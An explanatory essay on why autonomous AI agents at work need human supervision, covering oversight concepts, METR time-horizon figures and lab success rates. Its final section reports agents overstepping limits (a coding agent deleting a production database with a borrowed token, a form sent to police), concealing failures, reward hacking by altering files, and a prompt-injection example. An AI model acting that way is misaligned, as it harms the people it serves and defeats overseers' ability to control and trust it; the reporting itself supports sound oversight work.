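# Why autonomous AI teammates need human supervision at work, and for how long

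## What an AI teammate is and what supervising one means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without instruction at each one, using tools and acting on other systems. Companies now give some agents accounts, tasks and occasionally job titles, and place them in teams with employees. Laws, professional rules and company policies commonly require a person to keep supervising the agents.

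In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research group head who hands her professional correspondence to an agent. It sorts incoming messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. She owes different degrees of confidentiality to her correspondents, who include collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff.

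The correspondence agent chooses its own steps. It may look up a collaborator's last message, check the calendar, offer two dates and change its plan when the collaborator replies. A chatbot that drafts a reply when she asks for one is not an agent in this sense, since she chooses every step. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent's path is determined only as it carries out the task. Nobody can tell beforehand from an instruction such as "keep my Fridays free" exactly which meetings the agent will move or cancel.

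### Teammates, tools and autonomy

An AI teammate is an AI agent with a continuing role in a human team, where it and its colleagues depend on each other's work. The test of mutual dependence comes from decades of research on human teams, much of it military, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the report classes all three as tools because they have no interdependent part in the task and no shared understanding of it. The test also excludes groups of employees who each report separately to one superior and receive separate orders.

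Unlike a spam filter, the correspondence agent passes this test. A student cannot plan the week until the agent offers a slot, the agent cannot offer one until the manager confirms her travel, and the administrator books rooms based on the agent's replies. The same software, used once to clear a backlog of old mail, would be an agent but hardly a teammate.

Some designers object to the word "teammate". The committee kept the word but rejected the inference that a person and an AI system on one team must be equal in capability, responsibility or authority. An AI system can be a teammate and still have a supervisor, just as a junior employee can. The committee also reported general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge.

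"Autonomous" is a harder word, because a system can have autonomy in some respects and lack it in others, yet people use the word as though it were all or nothing. The committee therefore asks whom a system has autonomy from and what it has autonomy to do. A person under orders to act only on command has little autonomy for that action, while space hardware that switches itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions has a great deal, even though it isn't intelligent. The correspondence agent may be free to turn down a sales call without the manager's approval but need that approval to answer a journalist's interview request. Even when it doesn't need the manager's approval, the company's IT department may still control which files it can open.

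### Supervisory control

Engineers studied the supervision of automatic machines long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied aircraft, power stations and robots, developed much of the standard account. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) takes the term "supervisory control" from the office, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer that runs a process can have the same relationship with its operator. Sheridan divided the operator's role into five functions, which apply fairly well to supervising the correspondence agent.

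| Function | What the supervisor does | With the correspondence agent | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Settles goals and limits | Decides which messages the agent may answer alone | Before |
| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions for the system | Writes the instructions, sets access to calendar and files | Before |
| Monitor | Watches the work and makes small adjustments | Glances through replies as they go out | During |
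| Intervene | Breaks in to stop, redirect or take over | Cancels a reply, answers the journalist herself | During |
| Learn | Draws lessons for the next plan | Reads the week's refusals and changes the rules | After |

The 1984 text has "instruct" where later versions have "teach", and not every version has five functions. A text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society website lists six, counting the diagnosis of problems separately. The loops between the functions matter more than their names or number. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring, at very short intervals. After intervening, she usually goes back to the instructions. She uses what she learns to revise the plan only at long intervals.

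Supervising an AI agent differs in some ways from supervising a person. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he understands why something matters, and he will have learned much of the answer from his training and his years in the institution. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent lacks that background, and that a conversation may not change how it behaves the next day. Lou and colleagues warn that a model update or a new memory feature can also change an agent from one week to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The manager therefore has to write down much that she would leave unsaid to a person, and check the agent again after each change.

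### Advance, live and later supervision

Human supervision of an agent means a person sets its task and limits, watches or checks its work, and can stop or correct it. Laws usually call this "human oversight". The last column of the table divides supervision by time.

Advance supervision sets limits before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues list four things it covers. The manager states purposes, such as answering students within a day. She sets boundaries, such as never sending out unpublished manuscripts without her consent. She says what the agent should weigh when no rule covers a case, such as that her duty to her students outranks publicity. Finally, she specifies when the agent must stop and hand the matter to her, such as when a message arrives from the group's funder.

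Live supervision means approving or watching the agent's actions as they happen. Later supervision means inspecting what it did, and it can reveal faults that live supervision of single actions would miss. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, an agent declines a series of meetings over a week, each for a decent reason, such as someone else having the slot or the topic being peripheral. The refusals fall mostly on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The manager would object to that pattern at once but could not see it from any single refusal.

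Programmers who delegate work to coding agents already supervise in roughly this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) found four forms of oversight among them: setting instructions and limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. All the participants saw a need to constrain their agents in advance, but developers still felt they had little control over how the agents worked.

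Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The resulting model has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. The researchers had explained Sheridan's scheme to the participants before they drew, so the model's resemblance to it proves little. The differences are more informative. The model has separate stages for waiting, reviewing finished work, fixing it by hand, and writing recurring corrections into reusable instructions.

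### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI policy more often refer to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the common usage, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether the system would produce an output if the person did nothing. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person could prevent, change or override the output, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a manager is in the loop if the agent drafts a reply and waits for her to press "send". She is on the loop if the reply goes out after ten minutes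 unless she cancels it. The two arrangements look much alike on her screen, but if she is at lunch, only the second sends the reply.

Approval at a gate is live supervision from in the loop. For supervision on the loop, Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory involvement, which correspond to live, later and advance supervision. Supervision is live if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes, and later if she can act only afterwards. For example, a manager who reviews the day's replies at six in the evening is supervising live if they stay in an outbox until she has looked them over. If they have already gone, she can only change how the agent handles tomorrow's.

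A gate takes up a lot of the manager's time when an agent works through long tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action impossible by construction, which is too strong. If the agent sends thirty messages an hour and each takes a minute to check, the manager would spend half her working time on approvals. She could do that, but she would lose most of the benefit of delegating. The same work recommends layers of oversight that depend on the stakes, with approval reserved for decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people. For the correspondence agent, that might mean a gate for messages to journalists and the funder, and a switch for messages to everyone else.

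Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight always means being on the loop, because someone who must click "approve" for every output, and does so by habit, oversees nothing. This follows partly from their definition of an overseer as someone outside the chain that produces the decision. They allow that one person can hold both roles, and a manager who reads each draft before sending it is supervising in the ordinary sense, because she checks the agent's work and can stop it. Their practical point still holds that an approval step is no evidence that anyone examined the output.

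### Liability, audits and help from colleagues

Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to accept a penalty when something goes wrong. Answerability is wider, and means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Supervision is an activity, separate from both. Suppose the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had asked for it. Even if the manager wrote careful limits and read the logs every evening, on Baum and colleagues' account she must still answer for it, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The agent cannot take her place, since Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for a decision in the way a human teammate can. A firm may also have to pay for the mistakes of an agent that nobody supervised.

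In an audit, someone usually from outside the work examines a system or its records and reports a finding. Supervision after the fact is easy to confuse with auditing because it relies on the same records. But a manager who reads the week's log on Friday can rewrite the agent's instructions before Monday. Baum and Laux count this kind of periodic review as involvement in a live process because it shapes what the system does next, though they concede that the boundary with auditing is less clear than it looks. An auditor with the power to suspend the agent would be partly auditing and partly supervising.

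Teammates also catch each other's mistakes. The National Academies committee counts mutual support and back-up among the benefits of teams. For example, the agent may flag that the manager has promised the same hour to two people, but that doesn't make it her supervisor. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. A colleague who spots a bad reply but can only send the manager a note has checked the agent's work without supervising it.

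### Agents at work in late 2026

Large companies account for most of the recent growth in the use of agents. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents reported scaling agents that write software.

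These respondents' firms are unusually likely to use AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents report regular use of some kind of AI in at least one business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, puts the share of American firms using AI in a business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. The surveys' dates and questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

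Some firms already let agents act without review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% of respondents said they allow certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or are building systems to allow it within a year. The figure was 75% in July. Practice can hardly have changed that much in a month, so part of the fall probably reflects who answered.

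### Need, effectiveness and duration

Disputes about agents at work often confuse three questions. Whether an agent needs supervision depends on how often it errs or oversteps, what laws and professions require, and who must answer for the result. Whether supervision works depends largely on people, for instance whether the manager still reads the two-hundredth draft of the day. When supervision may stop depends on the evidence accumulated about the agent and on whether its errors were the reason for supervising it.

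Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If managers approve drafts without reading them, approval is a poor form of supervision, but the agent's mistakes are as harmful as before. A year of faultless scheduling might justify dropping the checks on scheduling, but it would not end a legal duty to have a person review certain decisions. That duty lasts until legislators change it.

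## How reliably agents finish real work

The everyday reason for checking an agent's work is that it may be wrong. Set out in steps, the argument from reliability runs:

1. The work demands a certain success rate.
2. Agents fall short of that rate on a material share of tasks.
3. Their failures are costly.
4. So someone must check the work.

The conclusion also depends on checking costing less than the failures it prevents. Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong and each mistake costs $500 to fix. Mistakes in unchecked work cost $50 a task on average, so a $20 check pays for itself if it catches at least two in five mistakes. If the agent gets only one task in a hundred wrong, mistakes cost $5 a task on average, and the same check loses money even if it catches every one.

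The success rate an agent needs also depends on the work. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known measurements of agents' abilities. In a note on common misreadings of those results, one of its researchers observes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify. The research manager's correspondence agent probably belongs in that group. If it handles 30 messages an hour for eight hours and gets 99% of them right, it still sends two or three bad ones a day. A programmer who can test a draft in a minute may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time.

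The rest of the argument therefore depends heavily on how often agents fail, and at what.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because scores on ordinary AI tests are a poor guide to practical ability.

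METR first works out how long each task takes a person, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. Each agent then tries each task several times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

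METR then fits a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the human time. METR's account of its statistical model gives a logistic curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. It is calculated from the same curve, as h × (1/4)^(1/β), rather than measured separately. A flatter curve (a smaller β) puts it further below the 50% horizon.

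Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

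METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate jobs. By the same reasoning, the correspondence agent's day is many short tasks. The manager needs to know, to within about a percentage point, how often it gets a five-minute task right, and she can't work that out from a 50% horizon.

The published time horizons have wide margins of error. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote in the note on misreadings that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest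 tasks in the set, so the results put only a loose upper limit on its ability.

METR (2026) had already enlarged its task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models soon reached the limit of what the larger set could measure. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

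The choice of tasks accounts for much of the uncertainty. When METR's analyst recalculated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the analyst attributed the difference to strong results on a handful of machine-learning problems.

METR's estimate of how fast agents' time horizons grow is much more certain than its estimate of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times were systematically off. METR's long-run figure is one doubling every six to seven months. Recent growth has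 been faster, with horizons rising about sixfold in the nine months after the original study, or one doubling every three and a half months. But whether to check an agent's work this week depends on its present horizon rather than the growth rate.

### From succeeding half the time to almost always succeeding

METR publishes no 99% horizon. One of its researchers estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. An agent with 99% success would fail only about three of those 300 tasks, so a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable.

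A mathematical model can bridge the gap, though only by assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Survival then works as it does for a radioactive atom, and the chance of finishing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as T50 has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. To find the longest task that an agent finishes with probability p, solve for t:

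t = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The length of task an agent can finish 80% of the time is 0.322 times the length it can finish half the time. The multiplier is 0.152 for 90% reliability and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent that can finish 16-hour tasks, or two days of skilled work, half the time would therefore manage tasks of about five hours at 80% reliability, two hours 26 minutes at 90%, and 14 minutes at 99%.

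Under the model, the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon, which can be tested with METR's data. The table compares the two horizons for four AI models. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is implied by METR's statistical account. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

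| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 10% | 3 h 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 25% | 5 h 9 min |

All four ratios are below 32%, three of them far below. Given how well these agents do on long tasks, they fail more on short ones than they would if their failure rate were constant. Raising the fraction t/T50 in Ord's formula to a power k gives a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. The chance of failure in the next minute stays constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 require a k of about 0.48. In METR's tests on tasks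 not used to fit the curves, a Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic one.

Success may fall only slowly as tasks get longer because an agent nearly always succeeds at some kinds of task and nearly always fails at others, and both kinds occur at every length. This can happen even if the risk of failure doesn't drop during any single task. The results for GPT-5 suggest this explanation more than the other possibility, that agents become less likely to fail as they work because the worst mistakes come early, when they misread what someone wants.

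Some of the mismatch also comes from the curve-fitting, because occasional failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic curve. When METR's analyst counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon rose from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth, still short of 32%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fall in that range, so a small change in measured success changes the estimated horizon a lot.

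Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate gives about four minutes, while METR's logistic formula, used well beyond its intended range, gives about seven seconds. Neither estimate is trustworthy, and METR is right not to publish one. The difference still matters to a supervisor because, if the failure rate were constant, she could limit the risk by assigning only short tasks. If failures depend on the kind of task, short tasks protect her less than a constant rate would imply, and she has to find out which kinds the agent gets wrong.

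### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. In November 2026, METR widened the range with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, which is close to the recent pace and shorter than METR's long-run figure.

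Models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

The way companies train these models may explain why they struggle with open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works best where a computer can check the result at once, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

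Two tests don't give a failure rate for judgement in general. Designing an evaluation that METR's own staff would use is hard, and plenty of capable programmers would fail at it. Grading arguments is closer to ordinary office work, which also involves decisions with no answer key, such as whether a student's request should outrank a colleague's or whether a report is good enough to send. These decisions are also expensive to check, because the supervisor has no test to run and must form her own opinion. In the $500 example above, weak judgement therefore raises both the failure rate and the cost of checking.

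### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Despite these fast gains, agents still failed to finish most tasks in either range on their own.

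The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. OpenAI gives the figures for monitoring, launching and serving in the table below. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds those for technical questions and building environments.

| Task | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
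| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Completion rates vary similarly across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

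OpenAI's figures also provide a second test of whether agents fail at a constant rate, this time on real work. If they did, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band are twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour band, so a 46% success rate in the shorter band should mean about 21% in the longer one. OpenAI found 35%. The March figure was also higher than predicted, at 13% rather than 5%. As in METR's data, success falls less with task length than a constant failure rate would predict.

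In an earlier report in the same series, from September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was unclear, which probably removed a good deal of work that nobody could easily verify. The sessions the classifier judged successful may also include errors that surface later. TechRadar notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

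Other laboratories describe a similar division of labour. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Only about one change in eight went through on the agent's work alone. Steering doesn't always mean correcting a mistake, since an engineer may simply add a requirement halfway through. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with the help of AI, not through fully autonomous contributions. However, METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

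### Paid freelance projects

AI researchers are an unusual workforce, and they know their agents well. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on a wider range of jobs, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so a decision to reject agents for such work based on the 2025 result is worth reconsidering. But a client who accepted every project from the best agent without checking it would still get something worse than a professional's work nearly six times in ten.

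The index sets a demanding standard, since a project can fall short of a professional's version and still be usable. But the standard is close to a buyer's own. A client who commissions an animation or a set of drawings wants work she can use as delivered, and partial success may leave her with most of the job still to do.

### Whether the figures are too low or too high

The measurements may well understate what agents can do. METR's analyst found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, and that correcting for noise in the human times might add another 20%, though that figure is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. At their largest, the three corrections together would raise the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 27 minutes to about an hour and a half.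 The corrections may overlap, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even with the full increase, the agent would fail one in five tasks of about an hour and a half, which is well short of a morning's work.

The failed human attempts also show that people get things wrong, so a fair test would compare the agent with the employee who would otherwise do the job. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. This is good evidence of the agents' value, but weaker evidence about whether their work needs checking, because the researchers were choosing help for themselves and would be there to review the results. Some of them complained of low-quality output that needed close review before anyone built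 on it.

OpenAI warns that part of the rise in its success rates may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The rate will rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, but it will understate improvement if researchers become more ambitious and delegate harder work. OpenAI's September report describes a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which supports the second possibility, but sorting tasks by human time removes only some of that effect. The change between March and October is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents improved. The October success rate is more useful because it describes performance on the work people were actually giving them.

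Naam argues, in contrast, that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR's scale would suggest task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, for current models.

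A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports the order of magnitude of Naam's figure. A logistic curve through the October success rates of 46% and 35%, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), crosses 50% at about two hours and 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The curve rests on only two points, both far above 16 minutes, so it can't confirm Naam's figure, but it makes a much higher one hard to defend.

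Naam's multiples are less reliable than the internal data behind them. He estimates the benchmark horizons of current models from a general index of AI ability, because METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure them directly. The gap shrinks to about 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google against the four hours he reports for Claude Mythos Preview, though this compares an older model with newer ones. The two sets of figures also assume different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to the task, such as a contractor on the first day, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as two hours on METR's scale might take a specialist 12 minutes. Much of the gap could disappear if both sets of figures were based on people with the same experience.

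In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its sample of human workers is small and biased. He draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program can mark every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise a mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces tasks depend on one another, goals shift, and people may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. METR has tested some of these differences and found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Agents also do worse on some other office work than on the software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

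Despite these criticisms, time horizons track a real and rapid improvement on the kind of work they cover, so Witkin goes too far in doubting that they show anything of substance. But they are a poor guide to what a particular employer can leave unchecked. The companies' internal rates and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence for that, and both support the claim that agents, even those using the strongest models of late 2026, fall short on a material share of tasks. The published averages are far too low for work that needs 98% success.

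Agents' failures don't justify checking all their work equally. An agent that succeeds at monitoring 79% of the time may be safe to leave alone if a missed warning wastes an hour of cheap computing, but not if it ruins a month's training. As success rates rise, each remaining failure can also become harder to deal with. The METR researcher expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

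Every internal success rate here also reflects some human supervision, because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of agents' output. An agent that took work from the same queue without anyone choosing for it would get more of the tasks that researchers had kept for themselves, and its success rate would probably be lower than the published ones.

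## Whether agents stay within their instructions and report truthfully

An agent that completed every task correctly could still be unfit to work alone. For example, the correspondence agent might answer every message well, but read the manager's personnel files to do so and tell her it used only her calendar. She would want to stop it despite its 100% success rate.

A second argument for supervision doesn't depend on how competent agents are. An employer can leave a colleague to work alone only if the colleague stays within their authority and reports truthfully on what they did. Agents don't yet do either reliably, so an employer should supervise them even on work they nearly always get right.

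Honest reporting also reduces the time supervision takes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 20. If it admits every failure, its supervisor needs to review only those 20. If it reports five of the failures as successes, she must check all 85 reported successes to find the false ones. She would spend less time checking an agent that failed 30 tasks and admitted all 30.

### Four kinds of failure

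An agent exceeds its authority when it does something the person in charge has not permitted. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. For example, an agent overreaches if it opens the dean's mailbox without permission to find Dr Smith's address, whereas writing to the wrong Dr Smith is a mistake.

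Nobody can list every forbidden act in advance, and an AI agent may do something that few employees would need a rule against. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. During an evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder, filled in a form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message ended up as spam and never reached the investigation. Haiku's instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms.

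Misreporting means giving a false account of the work, whether by inventing a result or by leaving out a failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, and other research in which agents misrepresented what a software tool had returned. Some of this misreporting may be simple error, but the supervisor still receives a false report.

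Agents can also exceed their instructions and conceal it. In a simulation reported by Exame, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose faults, so the result doesn't show how often an office agent would do the same. They also warn that 20 runs per model are too few to support a general ranking.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to track. In one of the Gemini runs, the agent altered files to make an experiment appear to work, although it had never applied the change being tested. Similarly, an agent that handles correspondence and is judged by how many messages are unanswered at the end of the day could do well by archiving the difficult ones. Reinforcement learning can encourage this behavior because the scores it relies on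 rarely capture everything the designers wanted.

Reward hacking also inflates success rates, so METR has reviewers check its test runs for cheating. Many companies in VentureBeat's survey let agents change live software based on automated tests alone, or plan to, which leaves no reviewers to check for cheating.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent obeys them. For example, a stranger might email the research manager and include a line at the bottom asking any AI system handling the message for her recent correspondence with the funder. A human assistant would see that the request came from the stranger, but a language model receives the manager's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text. Training teaches it to treat them differently, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Security engineers have long used the term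 "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks that authority.

The agent in this example is faithfully following the wrong person's instructions, without hiding anything or cutting corners. The manager can take little reassurance from its record on ordinary mail, because an attacker will write messages meant to fool it. Even if only one phrasing in 10,000 would work, the attacker can keep trying until one does.

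### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, gives a detailed account of what happened to the company's data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday, April 24, 2026.

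A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

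The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer database, along with the backups stored with it.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup he had was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

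Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered all the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours before it becomes final. Railway's dashboard already had that delay, but the route the agent used did not. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

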